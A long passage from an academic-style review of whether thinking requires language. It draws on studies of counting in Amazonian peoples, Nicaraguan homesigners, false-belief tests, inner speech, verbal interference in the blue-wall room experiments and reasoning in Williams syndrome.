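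If Carey is right, people without counting words should have trouble with exact numbers such as nine. The best-known test of this was with the Pirahã, hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Gordon reported that they did very poorly with more than three objects, and that their errors grew in proportion to the number, as if they were estimating. They made mistakes even when they only had to lay out one object for each of his, which suggested that they might have no idea of exact quantity.

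Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, repeated the tests with 14 adults, most of the adult population of one village. They also tested how people used number words. When they added spools of thread one by one, everyone used *hói* for a single spool, but when they started with ten and took spools away, some people used *hói* for as many as six. The word apparently means something like "few", so Pirahã does not have a word for "one".

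In the matching tests, the researchers presented some spools and asked each person to put down the same number of balloons in a line.

| How the researchers presented the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In an evenly spaced line, with the balloons alongside | 54 of 56 |
| In a line with irregular gaps, with the balloons alongside | 50 of 56 |
| In a line pointing away from the person | 24 of 56 |
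| In a line that the researchers then hid | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

The Pirahã could match large numbers exactly when they could put a balloon next to each spool, so they seemed to understand that one balloon too many was a mistake. They failed when they had to carry the number across time or space. Frank and his colleagues concluded that number words are a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of exact quantity, not the source of the idea. They suspect that Gordon's participants did worse because he used batteries, which may have rolled on the uneven surface.

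The result is disputed. When Caleb Everett and Keren Madora later tested Pirahã people in another village, the participants made mistakes even when matching objects one to one. Everett and Madora pointed out that people in the village Frank visited had received some teaching with invented number words. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which reviews three studies of the Pirahã, concludes that number words improve people's ability to recognise exact quantities above three. Both sides can accept this, since they disagree only about whether the Pirahã understand exact quantity without number words.

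A more basic objection is that the Pirahã have little use for exact numbers. They do not use money, measure things or keep track of their ages. The same may be true of the Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, whose language has no words for numbers above five. *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (Pica, Lemer and colleagues, 2004) found that the Mundurukú could compare and add large approximate amounts but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. Perhaps both peoples struggle with exact numbers because they rarely need them, and lack words for them for the same reason.

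### Homesigners who use money

Some deaf adults in Nicaragua have no language, although they live among people who count. They cannot hear Spanish and have never had the chance to learn a sign language. Researchers call them homesigners because they communicate with gestures they devised at home. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four homesigners, aged 20 to 29, who had jobs and handled money. All four could recognise coins and notes and judge which were worth more.

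The homesigners were much less exact when money wasn't involved. One held up nine fingers when retelling a cartoon about ten sheep. When they had to match a number of objects or knocks on the fist, they were right 93 per cent of the time for one to three, but only 33 per cent for larger numbers. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school scored 91 per cent on the larger numbers, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94 per cent, so neither lack of schooling nor deafness can explain the homesigners' difficulty. They probably didn't misunderstand the instructions either, because the experimenter used the same gestures to instruct the American Sign Language users.

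The homesigners nevertheless understood that a collection has an exact size. In one test, the experimenter put some objects in a box and held up that many fingers. She then stirred the objects, doubled them, or took one out, and asked how many there were. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97 per cent of the time when the number had not changed, and never when it had. They knew that removing one object from twenty changes the number, even though they couldn't reliably show twenty. This supports Frank's conclusion without relying on the disputed Pirahã result.

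According to Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013), homesigners' number gestures reflect Carey's two systems, since they are exact up to three and approximate beyond that. Having fingers is evidently not enough to make larger numbers exact. The homesigners often raised a finger for each object they could see, which helped, but none did so for each knock on the fist, when it would have helped most. Two of them did no better when the experimenter tapped their toes instead, leaving their hands free.

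The homesigners lack a full language, not just number words, so their difficulty with larger numbers could have a more general cause. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who encountered language late had difficulty even with quantities of up to three, which are thought not to depend on number words. Learning language late may also affect attention or memory. But Spaepen's homesigners did well with small numbers, so a general problem would have to affect mainly larger ones.

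### Where counting stops

A better comparison holds both culture and language constant. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) made one in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, which studied the Tsimane', farmers and foragers in the Bolivian Amazon. Their language has number words up to 100, but adults vary in how many they know. Fifteen participants could count to somewhere between 6 and 20, and fifteen could count past 40.

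The participants had to match a line of pebbles with one of their own, either alongside it or at right angles to it. The researchers used more pebbles in the next trial after a correct answer and fewer after a mistake. With the lines at right angles, the low-counters began to lose track between 7 and 11 pebbles, and the high-counters after 28. MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers* reports that someone who could count to 10 would start making mistakes at 8 or 9, and someone who could count to 15 at about 13 or 14.

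The low-counters started with two pebbles fewer than their highest count, but this did not determine the result, because anyone who kept answering correctly would have gone past that count. A more serious worry is that people who care about numbers may practise both counting and matching. In another study of the Tsimane', *Procedures and principles of number*, the highest number people could count to predicted how well they understood the principles of counting, but age and schooling did not reliably predict it. Interest in numbers could still affect both how high people count and how well they understand counting. To rule this out, researchers could teach some adults ten more number words and see whether they can match ten more pebbles.

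The Association for Psychological Science's *Counting Ability May Emerge From the “Cognitive Technology” of Number Words* also reports that low-counters were right only 70 per cent of the time when the lines were side by side and had more than five pebbles. This is odd because the task doesn't require counting, and the Pirahã in Frank's study, who have no number words, were almost perfect at it. Perhaps the low-counters tried to count the pebbles instead of pairing them off. Whatever the reason, performance on this task can't depend only on how many number words someone has.

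Da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language*, tested twelve speakers of Awetý, who said it is impossible to count beyond twenty in their language. The Awetý speakers correctly matched lines of up to twenty blocks 96 per cent of the time and up to twenty recorded knocks 88 per cent of the time. Speakers of Brazilian Portuguese scored 98 and 93 per cent, and the differences between the groups were not statistically reliable. This fits Pitt's theory, but the researchers did not test 21 or more objects, which would be the crucial test.

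### Words, fingers or pebbles

Awetý speakers count on their fingers and then look at their toes. Their expression for ten means roughly "our hands are complete", and their expression for twenty means roughly "our feet are complete". It is unclear whether they use the words or the toes to keep track of seventeen. Edward Gibson, who worked on both the Pirahã and the Tsimane' studies, told MIT News that the symbols used for counting need not be words and that fingers might work.

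People who have trained on an abacus can calculate by picturing its beads. In *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number*, Michael Frank uses this ability to argue that exact number requires both a way to represent the amount and a routine for using that representation. The shepherd has both, in her pebbles and her rule for adding and removing them. The homesigners can represent amounts on their fingers but have no general routine, which would explain why their fingers help them with only some tasks.

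Ildefonso, a deaf man who had grown up without a language, reportedly learned to use written numerals before he had one. He was 27 when Susan Schaller began to teach him, and in Steven Pinker's retelling, he learned to add on paper in three minutes. He may already have known a good deal about quantities, and one anecdote proves little, but it suggests that numerals can serve many of the same purposes as number words.

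*Language procedures and the nonperceptual origin of number word meanings* argues that children learn the logic of large numbers from the counting procedure together with general logical abilities, rather than by extending what they know about small numbers, as Carey thinks. If so, they might learn this logic from any procedure with the same structure. Spelke gives language itself a larger role by emphasizing grammar, but the Tsimane' low-counters are a problem for her view. They speak a complete language, with rules for combining numbers and nouns, and still seem to lose exactness near the last number word they know.

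Brian Butterworth and colleagues found that some Aboriginal Australian children whose languages have few number words did about as well as English-speaking children on tasks with up to nine objects. The Aboriginal children may have remembered the pattern the objects made. A pattern of nine counters can serve as a nonverbal symbol for nine, but it is harder to see how patterns would work for 28. The evidence therefore favours the claim that people need some system of symbols, though not necessarily words, to keep track of large exact numbers.

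### Understanding that others can be wrong

Between 90 and 95 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language, and few of these parents become fluent in one. Many of these children fail false-belief tests long after hearing children of the same age pass them, even when the tests use pictures and few words. Deaf children whose parents sign pass at about the usual age. The delay must therefore come from something about late access to language rather than from deafness itself.

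In the late 1970s and early 1980s, deaf children who had known only homesign came together at an expanded school in Managua, Nicaragua, and began to create a sign language. Younger children learned it from them and developed it further. Xie and Alanwar (2026) note in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that the language had acquired hierarchical structure within two cohorts.

In a 2009 study, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested signers from both cohorts. The first cohort were older and had more experience of other people, but they did worse on false-belief tests. They also used fewer verbs for mental states, such as "think" and "know", when they described films about people's beliefs. Over the next two years, some of them learned to talk more about mental states and got better at the tests. Experience of life evidently had not been enough for them to understand false beliefs.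 Learning the new verbs may have helped, though someone who comes to understand beliefs would also have more reason to talk about them.

Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, went on to test four adult homesigners. Instead of following the usual story, each participant saw plates with one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four, and discovered that those four were fake. Another person, who had seen none of this, then came in to choose, and the participant earned money for correctly predicting that person's choice. In a similar test, a matchbox turned out to contain a key, and the participant had to predict whether the newcomer would match it with a candle or a padlock.

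| | Predicted the plate of fake cookies | Predicted the candle or cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Hearing Spanish speakers without schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners systematically predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies and match the matchbox with the padlock, as if the newcomer knew what they knew. Their difficulty seemed specific to beliefs, because they had no trouble saying what someone on the other side of a table could see, or remembering what a photograph showed after the scene had changed.

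However, half the Spanish speakers failed the cookie test too, and they had spoken a language all their lives. These adults very likely knew that people can be mistaken, so the test must be hard for some other reason. Even if homesigners passed it as often as the Spanish speakers, all four would fail by chance about one time in sixteen. The researchers also mention that the homesigners may have assumed the hearing newcomer had somehow heard about the cookies, because deaf people often find that hearing people know things they have had no way of finding out.

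### Grammar, vocabulary or conversation?

Jill de Villiers and others think a particular grammatical construction is crucial to representing false beliefs. The sentence "She thinks that the toy is in the box" can be true even when the toy is not in the box, so a child who masters the construction has a way to represent a false belief. Some researchers argue that training young children on such sentences can lead them to pass false-belief tests. Fedorenko and colleagues, who report this argument, see reasons to doubt that children need language to develop such abilities.

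This can be tested in German, which uses a similar construction for wanting, as in "Mother wants that Andreas goes to bed". Josef Perner and colleagues found that German-speaking children understood these sentences well before they understood "thinks that" or passed false-belief tests, so knowing the grammar is not enough to understand false beliefs. A defender of de Villiers can reply that what somebody wants is neither true nor false, so the child must learn the construction with verbs like "think" and "say".

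In 2003, Heidemarie Lohmann and Michael Tomasello compared several kinds of training for three-year-olds, some of which used deceptive objects, such as a pen that looked like a flower. Children who saw the objects with almost no talk about them did not improve on false-belief tests. Children did improve after talking about how the objects looked and what they really were, even without the special grammar, and after practising the grammar without the deceptive objects. Those who did both improved most.

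Conversation and grammar thus each seem to lead to the same understanding, and children usually learn words such as "think" along with either. But these three-year-olds would soon have passed the tests anyway, so the training shows that language speeds up this development, not that it is necessary. If the infants who look longer when someone with a false belief doesn't act on it really understand what they see, some of this understanding develops when children have almost no language. Language might then help them use that understanding to make predictions.

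### Seeing that two pairs are alike

Many animals can learn to match one red square with another. Matching relations is harder. An animal shown a pair of identical shapes, AA, must choose BB rather than CD, although neither pair shares a shape with AA. David Premack reported that chimpanzees could do this only if they had learned a simple language of plastic tokens.

Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen tested this in 1997 with three chimpanzees that had no language training but had used tokens for abstract relations. They did as well as Premack's language-trained chimpanzee, Sarah. One explanation is that tokens turn the hard task of matching relations into the easier one of matching objects. If a chimpanzee has learned to associate a heart with any pair of identical things, both AA and BB make it think of the heart, and it only has to match heart with heart.

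Some animals don't even need tokens. Joël Fagot and Thompson found that a minority of baboons could learn to match relations without them, though it took thousands of trials. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two crows did so spontaneously, after learning only to match objects by colour, shape and number. Sceptics suggest that animals may respond to how uniform a pair looks, without having a concept of "same". Since this could explain the chimpanzees' success as well as the crows', it doesn't help to show that tokens are needed.

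Dedre Gentner and Mary Jo Rattermann found that relational words helped three-year-olds match objects by relative size. They showed each child two sets of objects arranged by size. The experimenter pointed to an object in one set, and the child had to find a sticker under the object with the same relative size in the other, ignoring one that looked identical but was in the wrong position. With detailed, distracting objects, the children chose correctly 32 per cent of the time. When the experimenter called the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby", they chose correctly 79 per cent of the time.

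The names probably helped by drawing attention to size. They would not have helped a child who did not already grasp that daddies are bigger than babies, so they did not create the concept of the relation. Infants can also detect "same" before they talk. After Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Gentner showed seven- and nine-month-olds several pairs of identical toys, the infants treated a new identical pair as familiar. A single example was not enough, which suggests that comparing examples can help in some of the same ways as a label.

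In 2013, Gentner and colleagues studied deaf children in Istanbul who had no sign language. One group did not use their gestures to describe where things were in relation to each other. Another group saw a card in one three-level box and had to find the card in the same place in a second box. They did worse than hearing children who had performed similarly on a different cognitive task, so a general delay is not an obvious explanation. But the deaf children may also have played fewer games in which adults point out "top", "middle" and "bottom" and show them what to look for. We don't know whether they would have caught up later.

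### What people learn without a language

A deaf boy whose family doesn't sign has nobody to tell him why his uncle is angry, what happened before he was born or how a bank works. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that this loss harms many aspects of cognition, but point out that people who grow up this way can still learn mathematics, reason about relations, work out chains of causes and acquire a rich knowledge of the world. Some of these abilities develop late.

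These achievements show that people can acquire some complex or abstract thought without first learning a language. They do not refute the narrower claim about exact number, because someone who learns arithmetic without a language may learn it from numerals. Even a narrow claim that relational concepts require language is implausible, because infants and crows can recognise sameness without words. Labels mainly help learners notice which relation matters.

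False belief is a harder case. Lupyan's team remark that we mostly find out what other people think because they tell us. If these reports are what the homesigners lack, they need language as a source of examples rather than as a medium for thinking about beliefs. This may make little practical difference to a child growing up today, since it is unclear where else she would get enough examples. But it would mean that the concept does not consist of words, which fits P.H.'s success after he lost the relevant grammar.

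No concept can strictly require learning a word for it from somebody else, because the first people to use the word had nobody to learn it from. Somebody began to count without being taught counting words, perhaps by matching things with fingers and toes, as the Awetý expressions suggest. Nicaraguan signers likewise developed signs for thinking and knowing without an older generation to copy. Lupyan's team say that few if any individuals could invent number words, but that we readily learn them once they exist. Nearly everyone may therefore need a community that has already worked out a system of symbols to learn such concepts.

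Researchers could test whether a system for keeping track of exact numbers has to include words. They could teach adult homesigners to put a pebble in a bag for each sheep that leaves a field, and then see whether they use the pebbles, without further teaching, to keep track of knocks, coins or days.

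## Inner speech and the use of words during thinking

Adults who grow up without a language have to think without words. Other people could use words whenever they think, and many say they do. A commuter looking at the clock may silently tell herself, "If I miss the 8.15, I'll be late for the meeting." Psychologists call this inner speech, and it is probably the most common reason for believing that people think in words.

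### How often people talk to themselves

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies inner experience by giving people a beeper that goes off at random moments of the day. They note what was in their minds just before the beep, and an interviewer later questions them about it in detail. On average, people report inner speech about a fifth of the time, according to *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* (Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues, 2015). They usually experience it as speaking in their own voice without making a sound. Some people do it much more than others (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, *Toward a phenomenology of inner speaking*, 2013).

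Thoughts with neither words nor images are about as common as inner speech. Hurlburt and Akhter (2008), in *Unsymbolized thinking*, say that people have them at roughly a quarter of waking moments. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, give the example of a woman wondering whether her friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck. She experienced the question as a whole, without hearing any words or picturing either vehicle. A picture could hardly have expressed her thought, because it would have had to show that the car and the truck were alternatives.

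These figures are evidence against the idea that conscious thought is always silent talking. But they are averages over everything people do while awake, so they don't measure how often people use words when they reason. Someone might rarely talk to herself silently on a walk but do so constantly while filling in a tax form.

### People with little or no inner voice

If people reason in inner speech, those who have little of it should reason badly. Nedergaard and Lupyan gave a questionnaire to 1,037 people and invited back some who scored high or low on inner speech. The final groups had 47 and 46 people, with similar ages and levels of education, and did four tasks:

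- **Memory:** type five written words in the order in which they appeared.
- **Rhyme:** decide whether the names of two pictured objects rhyme.
- **Switching:** alternately add 3 to a number and subtract 3 from the next, sometimes with no cue about which to do.
- **Comparison:** decide whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs are identical.

| | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
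| Words recalled in the right position (of 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Rhymes with similar spelling ("sock", "clock") | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes with different spelling ("drawer", "door") | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Switching without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Comparing silhouettes | 95.6% | 95.5% |

People with more inner speech were reliably better at remembering words and judging rhymes, but not at switching between tasks or comparing pictures. People took longer to tell two cats apart than to tell a cat from a dog. If this was because they silently named both animals "cat", the effect should have been weaker in people with little inner speech, but it was just as strong.

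Some people with less inner speech and some with more said they had talked aloud during the memory and rhyme tasks. Among those who did, the two groups performed about equally well. Speech seems to help with these tasks whether it is silent or aloud, although Nedergaard and Lupyan warn that their sample was small for detecting such a pattern.

The groups differed on tasks that are about words themselves. Judging whether "drawer" rhymes with "door" requires comparing how they sound, so it makes sense that hearing words in one's head helps. Switching between tasks is closer to reasoning because it requires keeping track of a rule, and people with little inner speech did it well. Some of them may have found a substitute for words. Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that some participants tapped their index finger for one kind of task and their middle finger for the other.

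The study could still have missed a modest difference in switching. Many people in the low group reported some inner speech, and a commentary, *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, argues that no one has yet been shown to have none. The results are therefore better evidence that people can manage with little inner speech than with none.

### Why introspection cannot identify the format of a thought

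Suppose a commuter hears the words "If I miss the 8.15" in her head as she thinks. Fodor would say that she thinks in mental sentences and that the English words are a translation of them. Someone who identifies thought with inner speech would say that the words are the thought. Both views predict that she will hear the words, so her hearing them doesn't help us choose between the two.

Reports of wordless thought don't settle the question either. The woman wondering about the pickup truck might have been using a mental language or some other format that she could not describe. Some philosophers suggest another possibility, that she was using the same processes as in inner speech but without the sounds that usually make people aware of them. People can report only what they notice, and they may not notice much of the process that leads them to a conclusion.

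Inner speech may come before a conclusion without helping to produce it, just as a radio commentator describes a football match without affecting the score. To find out whether inner speech contributes to thinking, researchers have to interfere with it and see whether the thinking suffers.

### Verbal interference and its controls

Researchers usually interfere with inner speech by having people repeat a word or syllable while doing another task. In a more demanding version, called shadowing, people repeat continuous recorded speech as they hear it. If they need words for the other task, they should do it worse.

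Verbal interference can impair performance even on a task that doesn't require language, because people do most things worse when they are also doing something else. *Language and Thought in the Motion Domain* compares this to talking on the phone while driving, which can impair people as much as being drunk. Researchers therefore also need to test a kind of interference that is just as demanding but doesn't involve words, such as tapping out a rhythm. They need evidence that the two are equally demanding, for example from their effects on a task that clearly doesn't require language.

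Suppose people solve number puzzles like those G.S. solved, and researchers have already found that repeating words slows people's reactions to a flashing light as much as tapping a rhythm does. The following scores are invented.

| Puzzles solved | Evidence that words help | No evidence that words help |
|---|---|---|
| With no second task | 90% | 90% |
| While tapping a rhythm | 88% | 61% |
| While repeating words | 60% | 60% |

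Repeating words lowers the score by 30 points in both columns. In the right-hand column, tapping lowers it almost as much, so people may have just been distracted. Without the tapping condition, the two results would look the same.

*What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* describes a study in which verbal but not non-verbal interference disrupted people's reasoning about false beliefs. When other researchers matched the two kinds of interference more closely for difficulty, both were similarly disruptive.

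In experiments on switching between addition and subtraction, people who have to remember which operation comes next do worse while repeating words. Repeating words does not have this effect when a plus or minus sign shows them the operation. The sums are the same in both cases, so words probably help people to remember the next operation rather than to calculate. Together with Nedergaard and Lupyan's results, this suggests that words are useful for switching but not necessary.

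If repeating a syllable doesn't impair performance on a reasoning task, that is also only weak evidence that language plays no part in it, since someone repeating a syllable may still be able to use the meanings and grammar of other words. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* notes that researchers use many versions of the suppression task and that it is not always obvious which is appropriate.

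Researchers also use verbal interference to study how people's native language affects their thinking. *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* compares how speakers of English and Mandarin divide what they see into separate events. If a difference between the groups arises because people silently describe the scene, it should disappear when they repeat irrelevant words. If the difference remains, their languages may have had a more lasting effect.

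### The room with one blue wall

The best-known interference experiments test how people find their way. In a plain rectangular room, diagonally opposite corners look the same. For example, both may have a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. A disoriented person can't tell these corners apart by the shape of the room, but can if one of the short walls is blue.

In 1986 Ken Cheng showed rats where food was in a rectangular box, took them out and disoriented them. When he put them back, they searched the diagonally opposite corner as often as the correct one, even though the corners had different smells and patterns. Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke later found the same in children aged 18 to 24 months, who ignored a bright blue wall when looking for a hidden toy, while adults went straight to the correct corner.

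Children begin to succeed at finding the object at about six, when many also begin to use the words "left" and "right". Among children aged five to seven, those who used these words were more likely to find it, while age, vocabulary and non-verbal intelligence did not predict success. But the words and the spatial skill might develop together without either causing the other.

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, tested whether adults need language to combine the colour of a wall with the shape of a room. Sixteen students watched an experimenter hide some keys in a corner. They then shut their eyes, turned around at least ten times, opened their eyes and pointed to where they thought the keys were. While shadowing newspaper articles (repeating them aloud as they heard them), they chose the correct corner and the diagonally opposite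 one, which had the same shape, about equally often, as rats and toddlers do. Without shadowing, they usually chose the correct corner.

In a later experiment, 16 other students shadowed a changing rhythm by clapping. They still chose the correct corner much more often than its twin. To compare the difficulty of shadowing rhythm and shadowing speech, the researchers had people do one or the other while looking for a letter L among Ts. Those shadowing a rhythm were, if anything, slower and less accurate, so that task seemed at least as demanding.

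The researchers then tested whether people who were shadowing speech had simply failed to notice or remember the blue wall. They hid a sticker directly behind either the blue wall or the white wall opposite, then moved both walls outside the room while the students had their eyes shut. Eleven of 12 students who were shadowing speech chose the correct wall. When the object was instead in a corner to the left or right of one of the walls, students who were shadowing chose the correct side but were as likely to pick the white wall as the blue one. They could remember color and direction separately, but not the combination "left of the blue wall".

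These controls are unusually careful, but the comparison of difficulty involved only five people for each kind of shadowing, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The rhythm also made people somewhat worse at finding the object, though less than the speech did. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues did not consider the question fully resolved.

Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe repeated the experiment in 2008 and found that the result depended on the instructions and the size of the room. People who were shadowing speech ignored the coloured wall if nobody had told them what the task would be, but used it if they had explicit instructions. A non-verbal spatial task interfered at least as much as shadowing speech, and in a larger room neither task stopped people from using the wall. If people needed language to combine colour with shape, neither better instructions nor a larger room should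 have made such a difference. More likely, shadowing makes people less inclined to use the wall when it doesn't seem important.

### Carruthers: sentences that join separate systems

Carruthers made the blue-wall experiments central to his theory of what language does in human thought. He accepts that people and animals share many systems for thinking about particular things, such as places, objects and other minds. Spelke (2000) similarly describes several core systems that develop early, each with a limited purpose, and suggests that people achieve skills such as reading and calculation by combining them. Carruthers proposed in 2002 that sentences do the combining. In the blue-wall experiment, this would happen as follows:

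1. One system represents the shape of the room and another represents the colours of the walls, but neither has access to the other's information.
2. Both systems send information to the language system, which is why people can talk about shapes and about colours.
3. Grammar allows words from any subject to go together, so the language system can form "left of the blue wall".
4. The person uses this phrase, often in inner speech, to direct her search.

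On this theory, nothing in her mind represents the corner as being to the left of the blue wall until the language system forms the phrase.

Fodor's argument about learning words seems to be a problem for this theory, because a child can't learn the meaning of "left of the blue wall" if she can't think it. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues reply that she can learn "left" from the system for shape and "blue" from the system for colour. Once she knows the words, she can combine them using grammar, so she never has to learn what the whole phrase means. This is a good answer to Fodor, because it explains how language could make a new thought possible without giving the child any new basic concepts.

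A further objection is that something must already have connected the keys with the blue wall before the person can say "left of the blue wall" and not "left of the white wall". Carruthers can answer that the language system makes this connection itself, since it receives information from both sources at the same time. But if one part of the brain can combine the information, it is reasonable to ask why no other part can.

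Some thinking apparently doesn't require language, at least in some animals. Valeria Sovrano and colleagues reported in 2002 that small fish could use the shape of a tank together with a blue wall to find the right corner. This makes it less plausible that people need grammar for the same task, though it doesn't refute Carruthers's theory, which is about human minds. Toddlers who hardly talk also use a coloured wall if the room is large enough.

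People with severe aphasia provide a more direct test. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues predicted that they would behave more like children and rats, but Judith Bek and colleagues found in 2010 that they could still combine a landmark with the shape of a room. This is evidence against the claim that people need language while doing the task. Evidence on development gives more support to a role for language. Also in 2010, Jennie Pyers and colleagues reported that second-cohort Nicaraguan signers described left and right more consistently than first-cohort signers and were better at finding hidden objects after being disoriented.

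Even if shadowing always made people ignore the blue wall, this would not show that the phrase is the thought, because the phrase might only be a reminder. Similarly, someone who ties a knot in her handkerchief to remember to post a letter may forget the letter if someone unties the knot, even though the knot is not her thought about the letter.

### Words as tools

The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought of words as tools. He noticed that young children often talk aloud to themselves while they play or solve problems, and that they talk more when they run into difficulty. A child who can't reach a sweet might say "I need the chair" and then fetch it. Vygotsky thought that children first learn to direct other people's behaviour with words, then use the same words to direct their own, and eventually stop saying them aloud, so that the skill of inner speech develops out of conversation.

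The philosopher Andy Clark compares words to mangrove trees. Trees usually grow on existing land, but a mangrove seed can take root in shallow water, where its roots trap mud until an island forms. Clark suggests that people sometimes think in a similar way, first putting a half-formed idea into words and then building their thinking around the words. Once a sentence is on paper, they can reread it, find a gap in it or wonder whether it is true. Bermúdez holds that people can evaluate a thought only by using a sentence, whereas Clark's comparison requires only that sentences make evaluation much easier.

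Words can also help people remember an intermediate result. To multiply 17 by 6 mentally, a person can work out that 10 × 6 is 60, keep saying "sixty" while working out that 7 × 6 is 42, and then add the two. Baldo and colleagues suggest that such rehearsal helps people keep information up to date as they solve a problem. But their results indicate that rehearsal cannot be all that matters, because some patients who could repeat words fairly well but had trouble understanding them were very poor at reasoning. Either reasoning benefits from understanding words as well as repeating them, or these patients' injuries directly damaged both their understanding and their reasoning.

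Labels, by contrast, make some features of a thing more noticeable. In 2007 Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland asked people to learn which of two kinds of imaginary alien to approach and which to avoid. Some people also learned a made-up name for each kind. Everyone found out after each choice whether it was right, so the names gave no extra information, but people who had them learned faster. In another experiment, learning that each kind lived in a different place did not help.

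Lupyan and colleagues report that people learn a category more easily if its members have parts that are easy to name, and that hearing a word makes people think of a kind of thing in a more general way. A bark comes from a particular dog that may sound large or small, but the word "dog" applies equally to all dogs. Hearing the word could help someone draw a conclusion about dogs in general, because she is less likely to be thinking of one unusual dog.

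### Whether words are special among tools

These experiments don't show that people must use words. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 can write down the partial result, 60. Someone trying to remember who is sitting next to whom at a dinner can draw the table, which will probably be easier than repeating a list of names. The people who kept track of a task by tapping different fingers had found a substitute that needed no equipment.

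Words have some practical advantages. They leave the hands free and are always available, and most people have practised using them every day since early childhood. Grammar also lets people combine words in ways that are difficult with fingers or drawings, as in "not the blue wall, unless the door is open". But written logic can express such combinations too, so any symbol system with the right structure may share this last advantage.

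The alien experiment is some evidence that words are special, because the names helped and the places did not. But a place is not much like a symbol, and people are used to finding things of the same kind in different places. A fairer comparison would give each kind of alien a coloured badge that people could later picture or draw. The badges would need to be as easy to tell apart as the names, and everyone would need the same amount of practice.

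If people given names for the aliens still learned faster, and were also better at applying what they had learned to new aliens, this would suggest that words have an advantage over other symbols. The advantage might come from something about words themselves or only from a lifetime of using them. Researchers could test this by running the same experiment with people who have used another system for years, such as expert abacus users, to see whether picturing beads helps them as much as saying words does.

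## Fluent speech with impaired reasoning

Fedorenko and colleagues argue that language does not guarantee reasoning. They cite impaired reasoning in people with Williams syndrome, Down syndrome or schizophrenia, and in people whose brain damage has spared their language. A convincing counterexample must combine normal language with poor reasoning, and critics have questioned whether these cases show either.

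### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome is a genetic disorder that affects about one person in 7,500. People with it have an average IQ of about 60, compared with 100 in the general population, and find spatial tasks such as drawing especially hard. Many of them nevertheless talk fluently. *Williams syndrome*, a paper on how they control their mouths, cites a study of conversations with 43 schoolchildren who had the disorder. The study classified 84 per cent of the children as fluent and articulate.

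*Early Communicative Development in Williams Syndrome* traces the interest in people with the syndrome to 1985, when a fourteen-year-old girl called Crystal came to Ursula Bellugi's laboratory in California. Bellugi's team found that Crystal and two other teenagers with the syndrome had excellent vocabularies and could understand and produce complex sentences, and described their language as "intact". Yet the teenagers reasoned at a level that the psychologist Jean Piaget thought typical of children under seven.

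Later test scores show a similar gap. *Impaired Spatial Category Representations in Williams Syndrome* reports that people with the syndrome knew more words than typical seven-year-olds. They were worse than seven-year-olds at finding the missing piece of a pattern, scoring about as well as five- and six-year-olds.

But a large vocabulary is only one part of language. *Language and Williams-Syndrome* (1997) compared people with the syndrome, including adults, with young children. Those with the syndrome had trouble with embedded sentences and with grammatical gender, which typical children master early, even though their verbal mental age was higher than the children's actual age. *Logic and felicity in the face of intellectual disability* (Achimova, Musolino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of French speakers who said "sous la fourmi vert" ("under the green ant"), using the masculine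 form of "green" although "fourmi" is feminine.

Bates (1997) reports in *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind* that older children and teenagers with Williams syndrome score close to their general mental age on most language tests. A teenager who both talks and reasons like a seven-year-old does not show that language can be normal when reasoning is poor. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of morphosyntactic skills in Williams syndrome* (Almería-Morena and Romero-Rivas, 2026) combined 38 studies and found that people with the syndrome had worse grammar even than typical people of the same mental age. Fedorenko's team allow for "subtle" problems, but their description of language in the syndrome as close to typical looks too generous.

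The evidence still counts against the idea that people with more language reason better. G.S. and S.A., who scored near chance on several grammar tests, were better at finding missing patterns than most healthy people their age. People with Williams syndrome have much better grammar but do much worse on similar pattern tests. This comparison holds even if the grammar of people with Williams syndrome is imperfect.

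An even better test would compare the understanding of people who have equally good language. Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology*, did something close to this with ten people who had Williams syndrome and an average verbal mental age of eleven. They matched each person with a typical child of the same verbal mental age, and also tested a younger group with an average mental age of six and a half. Achimova and colleagues report that the people with Williams syndrome had about as much general knowledge of animals as typical ten-year-olds, but understood life and death like preschoolers. For example, they had no category of living things that included both animals and plants.

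So someone can have the vocabulary of an eleven-year-old and know many facts about animals without having an eleven-year-old's concept of life. Someone who thinks reasoning requires language could reply that a person who doesn't realise that "alive" applies to trees hasn't fully learned the word. That may be right, but then knowing a word requires having the concept, so it is unsurprising that people who know the word have the concept.

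### Down syndrome, schizophrenia and brain damage

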